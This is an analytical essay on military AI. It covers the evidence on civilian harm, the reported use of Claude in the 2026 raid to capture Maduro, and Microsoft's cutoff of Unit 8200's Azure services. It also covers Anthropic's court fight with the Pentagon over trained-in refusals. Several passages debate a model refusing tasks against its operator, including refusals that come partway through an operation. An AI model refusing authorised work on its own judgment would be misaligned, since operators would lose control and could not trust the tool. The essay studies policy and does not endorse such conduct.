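Even the US government may not know which strikes used AI. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI, argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically. Supporters of the technology need the same studies to prove their case.

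Official casualty figures are too low to show whether AI has reduced civilian deaths. If the official count is close to zero both before and after a new tool arrives, it cannot show a reduction. When Airwars began monitoring Somalia, it noted that AFRICOM had admitted two civilian deaths in more than a decade. Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* estimates 77 to 156 civilian deaths during Trump's first term, of which US forces confirmed 13. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, AFRICOM accepts responsibility only when a preponderance of the evidence supports the claim, and it does not always disclose whether it interviewed witnesses.

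A useful study would need the same kind of strike-by-strike record as an inquiry into Lavender, together with the type of target, the rules in force and an independent count of the dead. It would also need records of attacks that commanders called off. If software warns that a family is in the house and the commander cancels the strike, the tool has worked as its supporters promise, but a list of completed strikes would omit this success.

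The comparison should be between units working under the same rules at the same time, some with the tool and some without it. The Pentagon could do this by introducing a system in stages and randomly choosing which units receive it first. It could also run the software on video from past strikes whose victims are known, such as the 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and her child (The Intercept, 2023). This would show whether the software detects the civilians and how often it raises false alarms, but not whether a commander would have heeded the warning.

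The study would have to be large. If AI cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 strikes with the tool and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, they would need about 900 of each. The Somalia comparison had 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other. The war on Iran, with more than 1,000 targets on its first day, could provide enough cases, but only if the Pentagon recorded what the software did in each.

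## The capture of Nicolás Maduro: AI in an operation of disputed legality

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed sites across northern Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas, and flew them to New York, where Maduro faced drug-trafficking charges. The raid killed few civilians compared with the campaigns in Gaza and Yemen. The main objection to it is that the United States had no right to carry it out, and better target identification could not have answered that objection.

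### The raid and its casualties

Preparations took months. The CIA sent a team to track Maduro, with help from a source close to him, and soldiers built a mock-up of the house where they expected to find him. About 150 aircraft took part. Some attacked air defences, antennas and military bases while helicopters carried Delta Force, an army special-operations unit, to Maduro's compound. FBI agents went along to make the formal arrest. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the force had waited for better weather partly to reduce the risk to civilians.

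Cuba's government said that 32 members of its military and intelligence agencies died. Counts of the Venezuelan military dead are 23 or 47, depending on the source. Two civilians are known to have died, one of them a Colombian street vendor, Yohana Rodríguez Sierra. These figures give a total of 57 or 81 dead, and the higher one matches the common estimate of about 80. Seven American soldiers were wounded.

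Nobody has established that both civilians died because of mistakes that better software could have prevented. Even if they did, perfect software would only have reduced the toll to 55 or 79. The other dead were soldiers and security personnel, whom humanitarian law generally allows an enemy to attack in an armed conflict. Whether killing them was wrong depends mostly on whether the United States had a right to attack.

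### What is known about Claude's role

In February the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation through the company's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Straits Times, *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*). Two unnamed sources also told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Neither report establishes what Claude did. TRT World's *US military used Anthropic's Claude AI in Maduro abduction raid* notes that the model's possible tasks range from analysing PDFs to guiding drones. The Journal's article, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, adds that the military may have used other AI tools for unclassified work. Anthropic told Fox News that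 it could not comment on any specific operation (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*).

Despite what some headlines suggest, a federal appeals court ruling from September does not independently confirm press reports linking Claude to Maduro's capture. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the court wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation". The court did not identify the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) points out that the link to Maduro came from press reports that Anthropic itself had placed in the record.

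The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) appears to discuss the same episode. The judge could not tell from the government's record whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the use, or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Anthropic could not have checked what Claude did, because it cannot see the military's prompts. The episode became part of a contract dispute in which the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). The dispute was still in court in November (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

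A separate story concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The headline of Lrytas' *D. Trumpui operaciją Venesueloje padėjo suorganizuoti dirbtinis intelektas* (2026), a Lithuanian article, claims that AI helped President Trump organise the operation. The text says that Trump consulted Grok beforehand, a claim it takes from The Independent, which took it from Time. Trump could have consulted Grok without its answer affecting the operation.

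The military probably used Claude, but the model's role is unknown. It may have translated messages or summarised documents without affecting the outcome. The raid is therefore not evidence that Claude made such an operation possible, spared civilians or contributed to any death.

### The legal dispute

Bombing a country and seizing its president breaches the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter unless the state consents, the Security Council authorises the action, or the attacker acts in self-defence. The Council had not authorised the raid.

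The Trump administration described the capture as a law-enforcement action in which the military protected FBI agents sent to arrest a fugitive. It said that the president had "inherent constitutional authority" to order the operation. American prosecutors had charged Maduro in 2020, and the United States did not recognise him as Venezuela's legitimate leader. American law supports parts of the administration's case. A 1989 Justice Department opinion held that the president could order arrests abroad even if they broke international law, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the abduction of a suspect from Mexico did not prevent his trial.

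These arguments do not address whether the operation was legal under international law. A state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own constitution, and its power to charge someone does not allow it to arrest them in another country. Calling the operation law enforcement also makes the deaths harder to justify. Police may generally use lethal force only when it is necessary to protect life, whereas soldiers in an armed conflict may attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat.

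Self-defence would be a better justification if the facts supported it. The administration had designated two Venezuelan gangs as terrorist organisations and alleged that Maduro led one of them, the Cartel of the Suns. He denied this, and some experts on crime in Latin America describe the "cartel" as a loose network of corrupt officials. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and international lawyers do not generally regard drug smuggling as one, even though it kills many people.

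Defenders of the raid would also have difficulty arguing that Venezuela consented to it. Edmundo González could have invited American forces in if he was entitled to speak for the country. The opposition's vote tallies indicated that he had won the 2024 presidential election, and the United States recognised him as president-elect in January 2025. But he had never governed Venezuela, and the administration's public case relied on law enforcement, not on an invitation from him. After the raid, the United States also worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who had denounced the capture as a kidnapping. That makes it difficult to present the operation as help for the rightful government.

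UN officials, several governments and many international lawyers said that the raid violated the UN Charter. Condemnation came mainly from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some governments, particularly NATO members, welcomed the operation, while others only called for respect for international law or a democratic transition. A government can welcome Maduro's removal without having a legal justification for the raid. The United States could have vetoed any Security Council resolution condemning it.

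The closest precedent is the American invasion of Panama in 1989, which led to the capture of its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who also faced American drug charges. The UN General Assembly voted 75 to 20, with 40 abstentions, to call that invasion a flagrant violation of international law. Such resolutions do not bind states, but most governments that took a side rejected a similar justification. The public arguments that the 2026 raid was unlawful are much stronger than those that it was lawful.

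### Why technical tests cannot answer the legal question

A hypothetical planning system locates a president's compound, predicts where his guards will be and plots a route around the air defences. Engineers can test its accuracy by comparing its predictions with the guards' actual positions. They can test its robustness by jamming its data feeds, and its obedience by checking that it follows orders and stops when told to.

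If the Security Council had authorised the raid the day before, an unlawful operation would have become lawful under the law on resort to force. The compound, guards and software would have been the same, so every test would have given the same result. Better test scores therefore cannot show that an operation is lawful.

An AI model might still be able to refuse to help with an unlawful attack, but it would need to know what the work was for. Military staff usually divide work into small tasks, which can hide its purpose. A model asked to translate a message about a change of guards would see the same text whether the soldiers were planning to free hostages or abduct a president. Even if the model recognised the purpose and refused, an obedience test would count the refusal as a failure.

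Humanitarian law does not fully capture this harm, because it treats the soldiers on both sides alike. Human rights law may cover it. In a 2018 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee stated that a country violates that right when it causes deaths through an act of aggression. On this view, the Cuban and Venezuelan soldiers killed could be victims of a violation even if every shot complied with the rules on targeting. The comment is not binding, and the United States has long denied that the underlying treaty applies to its actions abroad.

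### Walzer and McMahan on taking part in an unjust war

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that political leaders are responsible for the decision to go to war, and soldiers only for how they fight it. He reasons that governments conscript or persuade soldiers, who are seldom able to judge the cause. He also holds that soldiers on both sides may kill each other because each threatens the other. His view implies that a Delta Force soldier who shot an armed guard and spared civilians did no wrong, even if the raid was unjust.

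Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). A bank guard who draws a gun on a robber threatens him, but the robber has no right to shoot the guard. McMahan concludes that people do not lose their right to life merely by posing a threat. They become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an unjustified threat. If the raid was unjust, Maduro's guards were in the position of the bank guard, and the soldiers who killed them wronged them. The soldiers may have been misled or under pressure, but that only reduces their blame.

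Walzer's defenders reply that war is not like a robbery, because soldiers on both sides usually believe their cause is just. They add that if the law condemned everyone who fought for the wrong side, those soldiers would have less reason to spare civilians. McMahan accepts much of this practical argument and thinks the law should, at least for now, give soldiers on both sides the same rights, although their moral positions differ.

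McMahan's view does not by itself imply that the raid was wrong, because an illegal war can be just. Someone who believes that Maduro stole an election and that his guards knowingly kept him in power might conclude that the guards shared responsibility for an injustice. Others will answer that this did not justify killing them, or that the United States acted mainly to gain access to Venezuela's oil, which Trump openly named as a motive.

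Walzer's division suggests that a company supplying a tool has a limited duty to make sure the tool helps soldiers obey the rules of fighting, and should leave the decision about war to the government. Amodei took a similar position in February 2026, when he said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). But Walzer excuses soldiers partly because they are under pressure and in danger. A company that can turn down a contract, and whose staff work far from the fighting, has a weaker claim to that excuse.

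On McMahan's view, the supplier must also consider whether the war is just. Its responsibility would depend on how much its tool contributed, what it could foresee and whether it could reasonably have refused. A company that sells a general-purpose language model to a large military can foresee that the military will use force, though not each raid, and can look at how it has used force before. The company would therefore need to think about likely wars before signing a contract, and reconsider when one begins. However, company executives may be worse than an elected government at judging whether a war is just, and may have less information.

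Criminal law is closer to Walzer's view. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, only people who can control or direct a state's actions can commit the crime of aggression. After the Second World War, American tribunals acquitted the directors of the German firms Krupp and IG Farben of charges concerning aggressive war. But a British court convicted two men who had supplied poison gas knowing that the SS was using it to murder prisoners. A supplier therefore faces much greater legal danger for knowingly assisting a war crime than for assisting an unlawful war.

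### Whether cheaper force makes war more likely

Critics of military AI argue that governments will use force more often if it costs them less. A simple model shows how this could happen. A government that looks only at its own gains and losses attacks when

p × G > (1 − p) × L + K

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure, and K the price that voters, courts or other states impose for an unlawful attack, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose that G is 100, L is 300 and K is zero. The government attacks if its chance of success is above 75%. Software that raises the chance from 70% to 80% turns a raid it would have rejected into one it carries out. If K is 40, the government needs a chance above 85%, and the same software no longer changes the decision.

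The model leaves out many influences on leaders' decisions, including anger, ideology and mistakes. But some evidence suggests that low risk to a country's own troops weakens political checks. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya could continue past a 60-day statutory limit without approval from Congress, partly because American forces faced little danger. In late 2025 the Trump administration reportedly made a similar argument about its drone strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs.

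The best evidence against the claim is that governments have carried out such operations without AI. The United States sent more than 20,000 troops into Panama to capture Noriega, and 23 of them died. The Venezuelan raid also took many aircraft and months of rehearsal. Easier raids may also replace larger wars, since a government that can seize one man in a night has less need to invade. In that case the number of operations could rise while total deaths fell.

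A credible threat might even make the attack unnecessary. Maduro turned down an offer of exile in Turkey in late December, but he might have accepted if he had expected the raid to succeed. His acceptance would have saved lives, but it would not have settled the legal problem, because Article 2(4) bans threatening force as well as using it.

AI plausibly makes small operations against weak opponents somewhat more likely, but the evidence comes from drones and air power, and nobody has measured the effect of AI itself. A tool that reduces the risk to soldiers could make it easier to send them on justified interventions and unlawful raids alike. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 helped to discourage the United States from acting against the genocide in Rwanda the following year, and such a tool would have made it easier to send soldiers there.

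## Microsoft and Anthropic: suppliers that restrict military use

A supplier that wants to control how an army uses its product must set conditions, usually in a usage policy. It must also find out whether the customer follows them, and be able to act if the customer does not. Anthropic could not see what the US military did with Claude during the raid on Caracas. Microsoft and Anthropic have both restricted military use of their products in disputes that did not begin with a product fault. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off services that an Israeli intelligence unit was reportedly using for mass surveillance, and in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes.

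### Palestinian phone calls on Azure

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rents out storage, computing power and AI tools such as translation. In August 2025 the Guardian reported on Azure's use by Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit whose data scientists also built software for finding militants. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a plan to give the unit a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit then built a system that recorded Palestinians' mobile calls in both Gaza and the West Bank, millions of them a day, and kept the audio.

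Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data Unit 8200 meant to store. Leaked company documents listed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). It is unclear how much of this data belonged to the unit.

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes and identify targets during the war in Gaza. The unit reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate what it intercepted, and could compare the results with the output of Israel's targeting software. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) also reports the sources' claim that the army used stored information to blackmail people, detain them or justify killings afterwards. All these claims about how the material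 was used come from unnamed sources. The evidence that the calls were stored is stronger, because Microsoft later found support for parts of the report in its own records.

Azure apparently worked as a storage service should, keeping the recordings and letting officers play them back. Its capacity probably contributed to the harm, because a unit with almost unlimited storage can record a whole population and look for reasons later, instead of having to choose whose calls to keep.

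### What Microsoft's reviews could find

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

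A review with such large blind spots proves little by finding nothing. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Microsoft's products did or did not contribute to harm. Suppose also that a review of this kind would find evidence in three out of ten cases where they did, and would never find false evidence. After a review that finds nothing, the probability that the products contributed is

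(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

so it has fallen only from 50% to 41%. The figure of three in ten is invented, but the May review clearly missed something, because a second one reached a different result within months.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response* records that Microsoft first told the Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the army planned to store. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of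 service.

The reviewers did not read the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their data. They worked from the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with "information we could not access".

The privacy promise is reasonable, since a hospital or a newspaper would hardly store its records with a company that reads them. But it also means that Microsoft cannot check compliance with its ban on mass surveillance by looking at what a customer has stored, and has to rely on indirect signs. There were several in this case: the customer was an eavesdropping agency, it had asked for a segregated area, and the army's data ran to thousands of terabytes. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) argues that years of reports about Israel's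 treatment of Palestinians had already given Microsoft "ample reason" for closer checks.

Microsoft acted on the surveillance but not on the reported use of the calls in bombing. In May 2025 it described its terms as banning any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, this bans helping to plan any air strike, lawful or not, which is an odd rule for a company with military customers. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, gives mass surveillance as the example of a banned use and does not mention harm, though the contracts themselves may not have changed. The report also does not say whether the new evidence affects the earlier conclusion that nothing linked Microsoft's products to the targeting of people.

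### After Microsoft disabled the services

The final report appeared in June 2026 and left Covington's findings unchanged. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, and the services stayed off. The company also announced changes to its procedures, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) describes as an effort to make its human rights controls more effective. The changes include closer review of national security contracts before signing, new reviews when a conflict changes the circumstances, and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously.

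Another change concerns how Microsoft manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A cleared employee may learn what a military customer is doing and be unable to tell headquarters. In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli office had been open enough about the defence ministry's use of its systems. The head of the office, Alon Haimovich, was leaving, and several other managers had reportedly left. Microsoft declined to comment on the investigation, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, and the final report does not mention the departures. If Globes is right, some employees in Israel may have known things that the people responsible for Microsoft's human rights policy did not.

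Switching off the services probably had little practical effect. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, and the data appears to have left the country where Microsoft held it soon after the first report. JNS reports that some Israeli defence systems have since moved to Amazon and Google. Those two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel under the Nimbus programme, which aims to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Microsoft ended its part in storing the calls, but no public evidence shows that the army stopped recording them or deleted any recordings.

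The restriction was also narrow. Smith said that Microsoft would continue to help protect Israel's cybersecurity, and Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied other products to the ministry. Even so, the ministry lost the restricted services at short notice, and other customers learned that Microsoft might enforce its terms against a government.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

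Microsoft enforced a rule its customer had already accepted, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over whether the department would accept the company's rules at all. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. A contract worth $200 million followed in July. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses".

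Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The next day the United States attacked Iran, and Maven was reportedly still using Claude.

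In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously associated with foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, but a court blocked that order on 26 March.

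### Reliability and the two refused uses

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei's main argument against fully autonomous weapons is that today's AI models are not reliable enough. This objection is largely about technical safety, so it weakens as engineers reduce the error rate. If a model mistakes farmers for soldiers one time in 50, they can in principle reduce that to one in 5,000. In a February statement, Amodei conceded that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence.

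Other objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons were reliable. Some people think that a human being should make every decision to kill, or that nobody can be held responsible when a machine does. A force of autonomous weapons would also let a few people at the top use violence without the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. But a company that excludes these weapons mainly because they are unreliable should expect to drop the exclusion once tests show that they are reliable enough.

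The objection to mass surveillance is different, because better accuracy would reduce false accusations but not the loss of privacy or the power the government gains. If a government monitors the messages of 340 million people to find 3,400 plotters, a system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people will lead to false accusations against about 3.4 million of them. A perfect system would still read everyone's messages. It may even be more dangerous than the faulty one, because officials who want to find critics or journalists could use it to do so without mistakes.

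Anthropic's surveillance exclusion protects only Americans, while Microsoft's rule covers civilians everywhere. Smith said Microsoft had applied its rule in every country. If Unit 8200 had been an American agency, Anthropic's exclusion would not have stopped it from using Claude to translate the Palestinians' calls it recorded.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The main steps in 2026 were these:

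| Date | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation and Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude |
| April | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | Judges refuse to suspend the separate Pentagon exclusion while they hear the case |
| 27 August | California | Lin rules the designation before her unlawful |
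| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Three judges uphold the separate exclusion by two to one |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | The government asks the full court to refuse |

The California case concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms does not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Judge*). In her view, the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage was also less credible because it kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic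 blacklist*).

The law in the Washington case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's opinions.

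Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean hostile or deceptive conduct because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She also thought the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose terms it dislikes. National Law Review similarly argues that an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying can also deny the government access, and so might count as a risk.

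The government's best argument is that it cannot inspect a language model as it would hardware. Its lawyers called such models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". If a supplier trains a model to refuse some tasks, the buyer may not discover all the refusals until an officer needs an answer. The argument supports buying a different model, or demanding a list of restrictions and tests to check it. It gives less support to a ban that also covers contractors, although the majority accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system.

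The case also shows that technical safety depends on who writes the specification. When Claude refuses a task that Anthropic has excluded, it behaves as Anthropic intended, but an officer who believes the contract should allow the task will see the refusal as a failure.

The August ruling left the exclusion in the Washington case in force, and Axios expected the government to appeal. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full D.C. Circuit. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and full-court rehearings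 are rare. Any decision will interpret procurement law, without settling whether either of the two refused uses is lawful or wise.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. The passages it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but say the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment a few days later ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters running and involve staff with security clearances.

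OpenAI and Anthropic exclude similar uses on paper, but they differ in who can change the exclusion on weapons. OpenAI's clause follows the department's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. If the department relaxes that policy, OpenAI's clause relaxes too. Changing Anthropic's exclusion would have required Anthropic's agreement.

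Press reports indicate that other suppliers have accepted looser terms. In February 2026 xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of Grok on classified systems. In April Google reportedly agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Without a veto, Google has little means of enforcing these stated expectations.

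The Pentagon could therefore replace Anthropic, though it would lose some time and quality. One supplier's refusal has a limited effect when competitors will do the work, as happened when Unit 8200 moved away from Azure. A shared minimum standard would have more effect, but suppliers who agree on terms among themselves may face problems under competition law, and the government could still favour a company that didn't join the agreement.

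### Whether governments or suppliers should decide

The Pentagon has a strong democratic argument for its position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut funding or hold hearings, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors, who also have investors to satisfy. A commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse partway through, and an unexpected refusal could lead to deaths, including those of civilians the operation was meant to protect. A company may also know less than the government about the threat.

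Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees that the military must make operational decisions, and says that the two exclusions concern "high-level usage areas". On this view, Anthropic resembles a firm that will build trucks for an army but not mines. The army decides how to use the trucks and can buy mines from someone else. Smith similarly told staff that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that it decides what to sell.

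The analogy works for a refusal made openly before the sale, but less well for a product that the supplier keeps changing afterwards, because a truck does not gain new restrictions after delivery. The D.C. Circuit majority worried that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised. A contract could address this by fixing the restrictions in advance and requiring the supplier to give notice of how any new version behaves. The supplier could still refuse a use, but the customer would know about the refusal in advance.

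Critics of "all lawful uses" argue that the law sets too low a standard. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but software could combine millions of them into a file on almost anyone's movements and friends. Legislators wrote the rules when this would have taken too many people to be practical.

A contract for all lawful uses in effect permits every use that the customer believes, or claims, to be lawful, because the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful during an operation. The Trump administration considered the capture of Maduro lawful, while many international lawyers considered it a breach of the UN Charter. Such a contract would in practice have covered the raid, because it gives the supplier no way to get a court's ruling in time.

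The democratic argument is also weaker for harm abroad. Families in Gaza or Minab have no vote in Israel or the United States, so elections give them little protection. They also have no say in what Anthropic or Microsoft decides, and a company could refuse military work that would protect them as easily as work that would harm them. A supplier's refusal is best seen as an extra check on a government, useful when courts and legislatures are slow. It cannot replace courts and legislatures, because companies may drop their principles when a large contract is at stake.

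None of this requires the government to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, and it could have ended the contract. On whether it may also penalise the company, the two courts applied different laws and disagreed about the government's motive.

### What a supplier can see or stop on an isolated network

Microsoft could identify the storage and switch it off because the data was on its commercial cloud. But militaries keep their most sensitive work on networks with no connection to the public internet. To use a language model there, they need a copy running on servers inside the network, so the supplier's engineers outside cannot read officers' questions or the model's answers.

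| Where the product runs | What the supplier can usually see | What the supplier can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own commercial cloud | Which services the customer uses, how much and where; the content only if the terms allow it | It can disable an account within minutes |
| The customer's own servers | Almost nothing after delivery | It can withhold updates and refuse to renew |
| An isolated classified network | What the customer or its own cleared staff may report | It can withhold new versions; refusals already trained into the model continue |

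Training is the only restriction in the last row that works at the moment of use without anyone's help, but it is also the kind that the D.C. Circuit treated as manipulation. It is imprecise because the purpose of a small task can be unclear, as with the message about a change of guards. A request to summarise 500 phone transcripts may not show whether the callers are Americans or whether a judge has approved the interception. A model trained to refuse all such requests will also refuse lawful intelligence work, but if the model is trained to accept them, the exclusion depends on the customer's honesty.

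Filters that run beside the model can look for patterns across many requests, such as a steady flow of transcripts from one city. But on an isolated network, the customer controls the machines and decides whether the supplier receives any alerts. Staff with security clearances can help, but Microsoft's trouble with its Israeli office suggests that employees who depend on a government for their clearance may be unable or reluctant to report what they learn.

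A supplier could ask for an independent inspector with a security clearance, who would check a sample of uses and report only whether the customer had kept to the terms. Neither company has described such an arrangement for its military customers. Without one, a supplier relies mainly on the customer's promise to follow the usage policy on a classified network, and will probably learn of a breach from a journalist, as Microsoft did.

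### Whether the exclusions reach a human-approved strike

Anthropic's two exclusions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, would not have applied to the deadliest cases, so a supplier with the same terms could have provided software for them without breaking its terms. An officer approved each strike on a family home in Gaza, though reportedly sometimes after looking at the target for only 20 seconds. American commanders approved the strike on the school in Minab, and soldiers carried out the raid in Caracas. No one has shown that any of these operations relied on a fully autonomous weapon, and none was mass surveillance of Americans.

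The word "fully" narrows the exclusion on weapons further, because a customer could comply by having a person approve each attack. If a program selects a target, chooses the bomb and plans the route, and an officer has ten seconds to approve the attack by pressing a button, the weapon is not fully autonomous, even though the officer has added almost nothing.

Anthropic's restrictions were once broader. In 2024 it let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on the design or use of weapons. The ban on weapons use might well have covered help with choosing targets for a strike. If Anthropic's account of the talks is right, it offered to drop all such restrictions but keep the two exclusions. That would make its position more moderate than much of the coverage suggested, and the Pentagon's refusal harder to explain by operational need alone.

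Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance covers only one step of the targeting process in Gaza, the collection of calls. It would not cover a strike planned from a single lawful wiretap, however many civilians the planners expected to kill. To cover such a strike, a supplier would have to set terms on the use of force, such as a recent image of each target, a minimum time for human review or a limit on civilian deaths. Those terms are close to the operational decisions that Amodei leaves to the military, and the supplier could not check from outside whether they were followed. It could still ask what procedures the customer follows before signing, and decline if the answer is poor.

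### When knowing supply becomes complicity

A usage policy is a private contract, and breaking it is not a crime. But a supplier can break the law by helping a customer commit a crime, even if it breaks no contract. Criminal courts generally ask whether somebody committed the main crime, whether the supplier's help had a substantial effect on it, and what the supplier knew or intended.

Courts differ on whether a helper must intend to assist a crime or only know that the help will do so. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone mostly required only knowledge. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that a person assist "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is harder to prove against a company whose only motive is profit. Knowledge was enough in the British trial of the men who sold poison gas to the SS, and for a Dutch appeal court that in 2007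 sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 17 years for complicity in war crimes. In the 1980s he had sold Iraq chemicals that he knew the regime would use to make mustard gas. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group.

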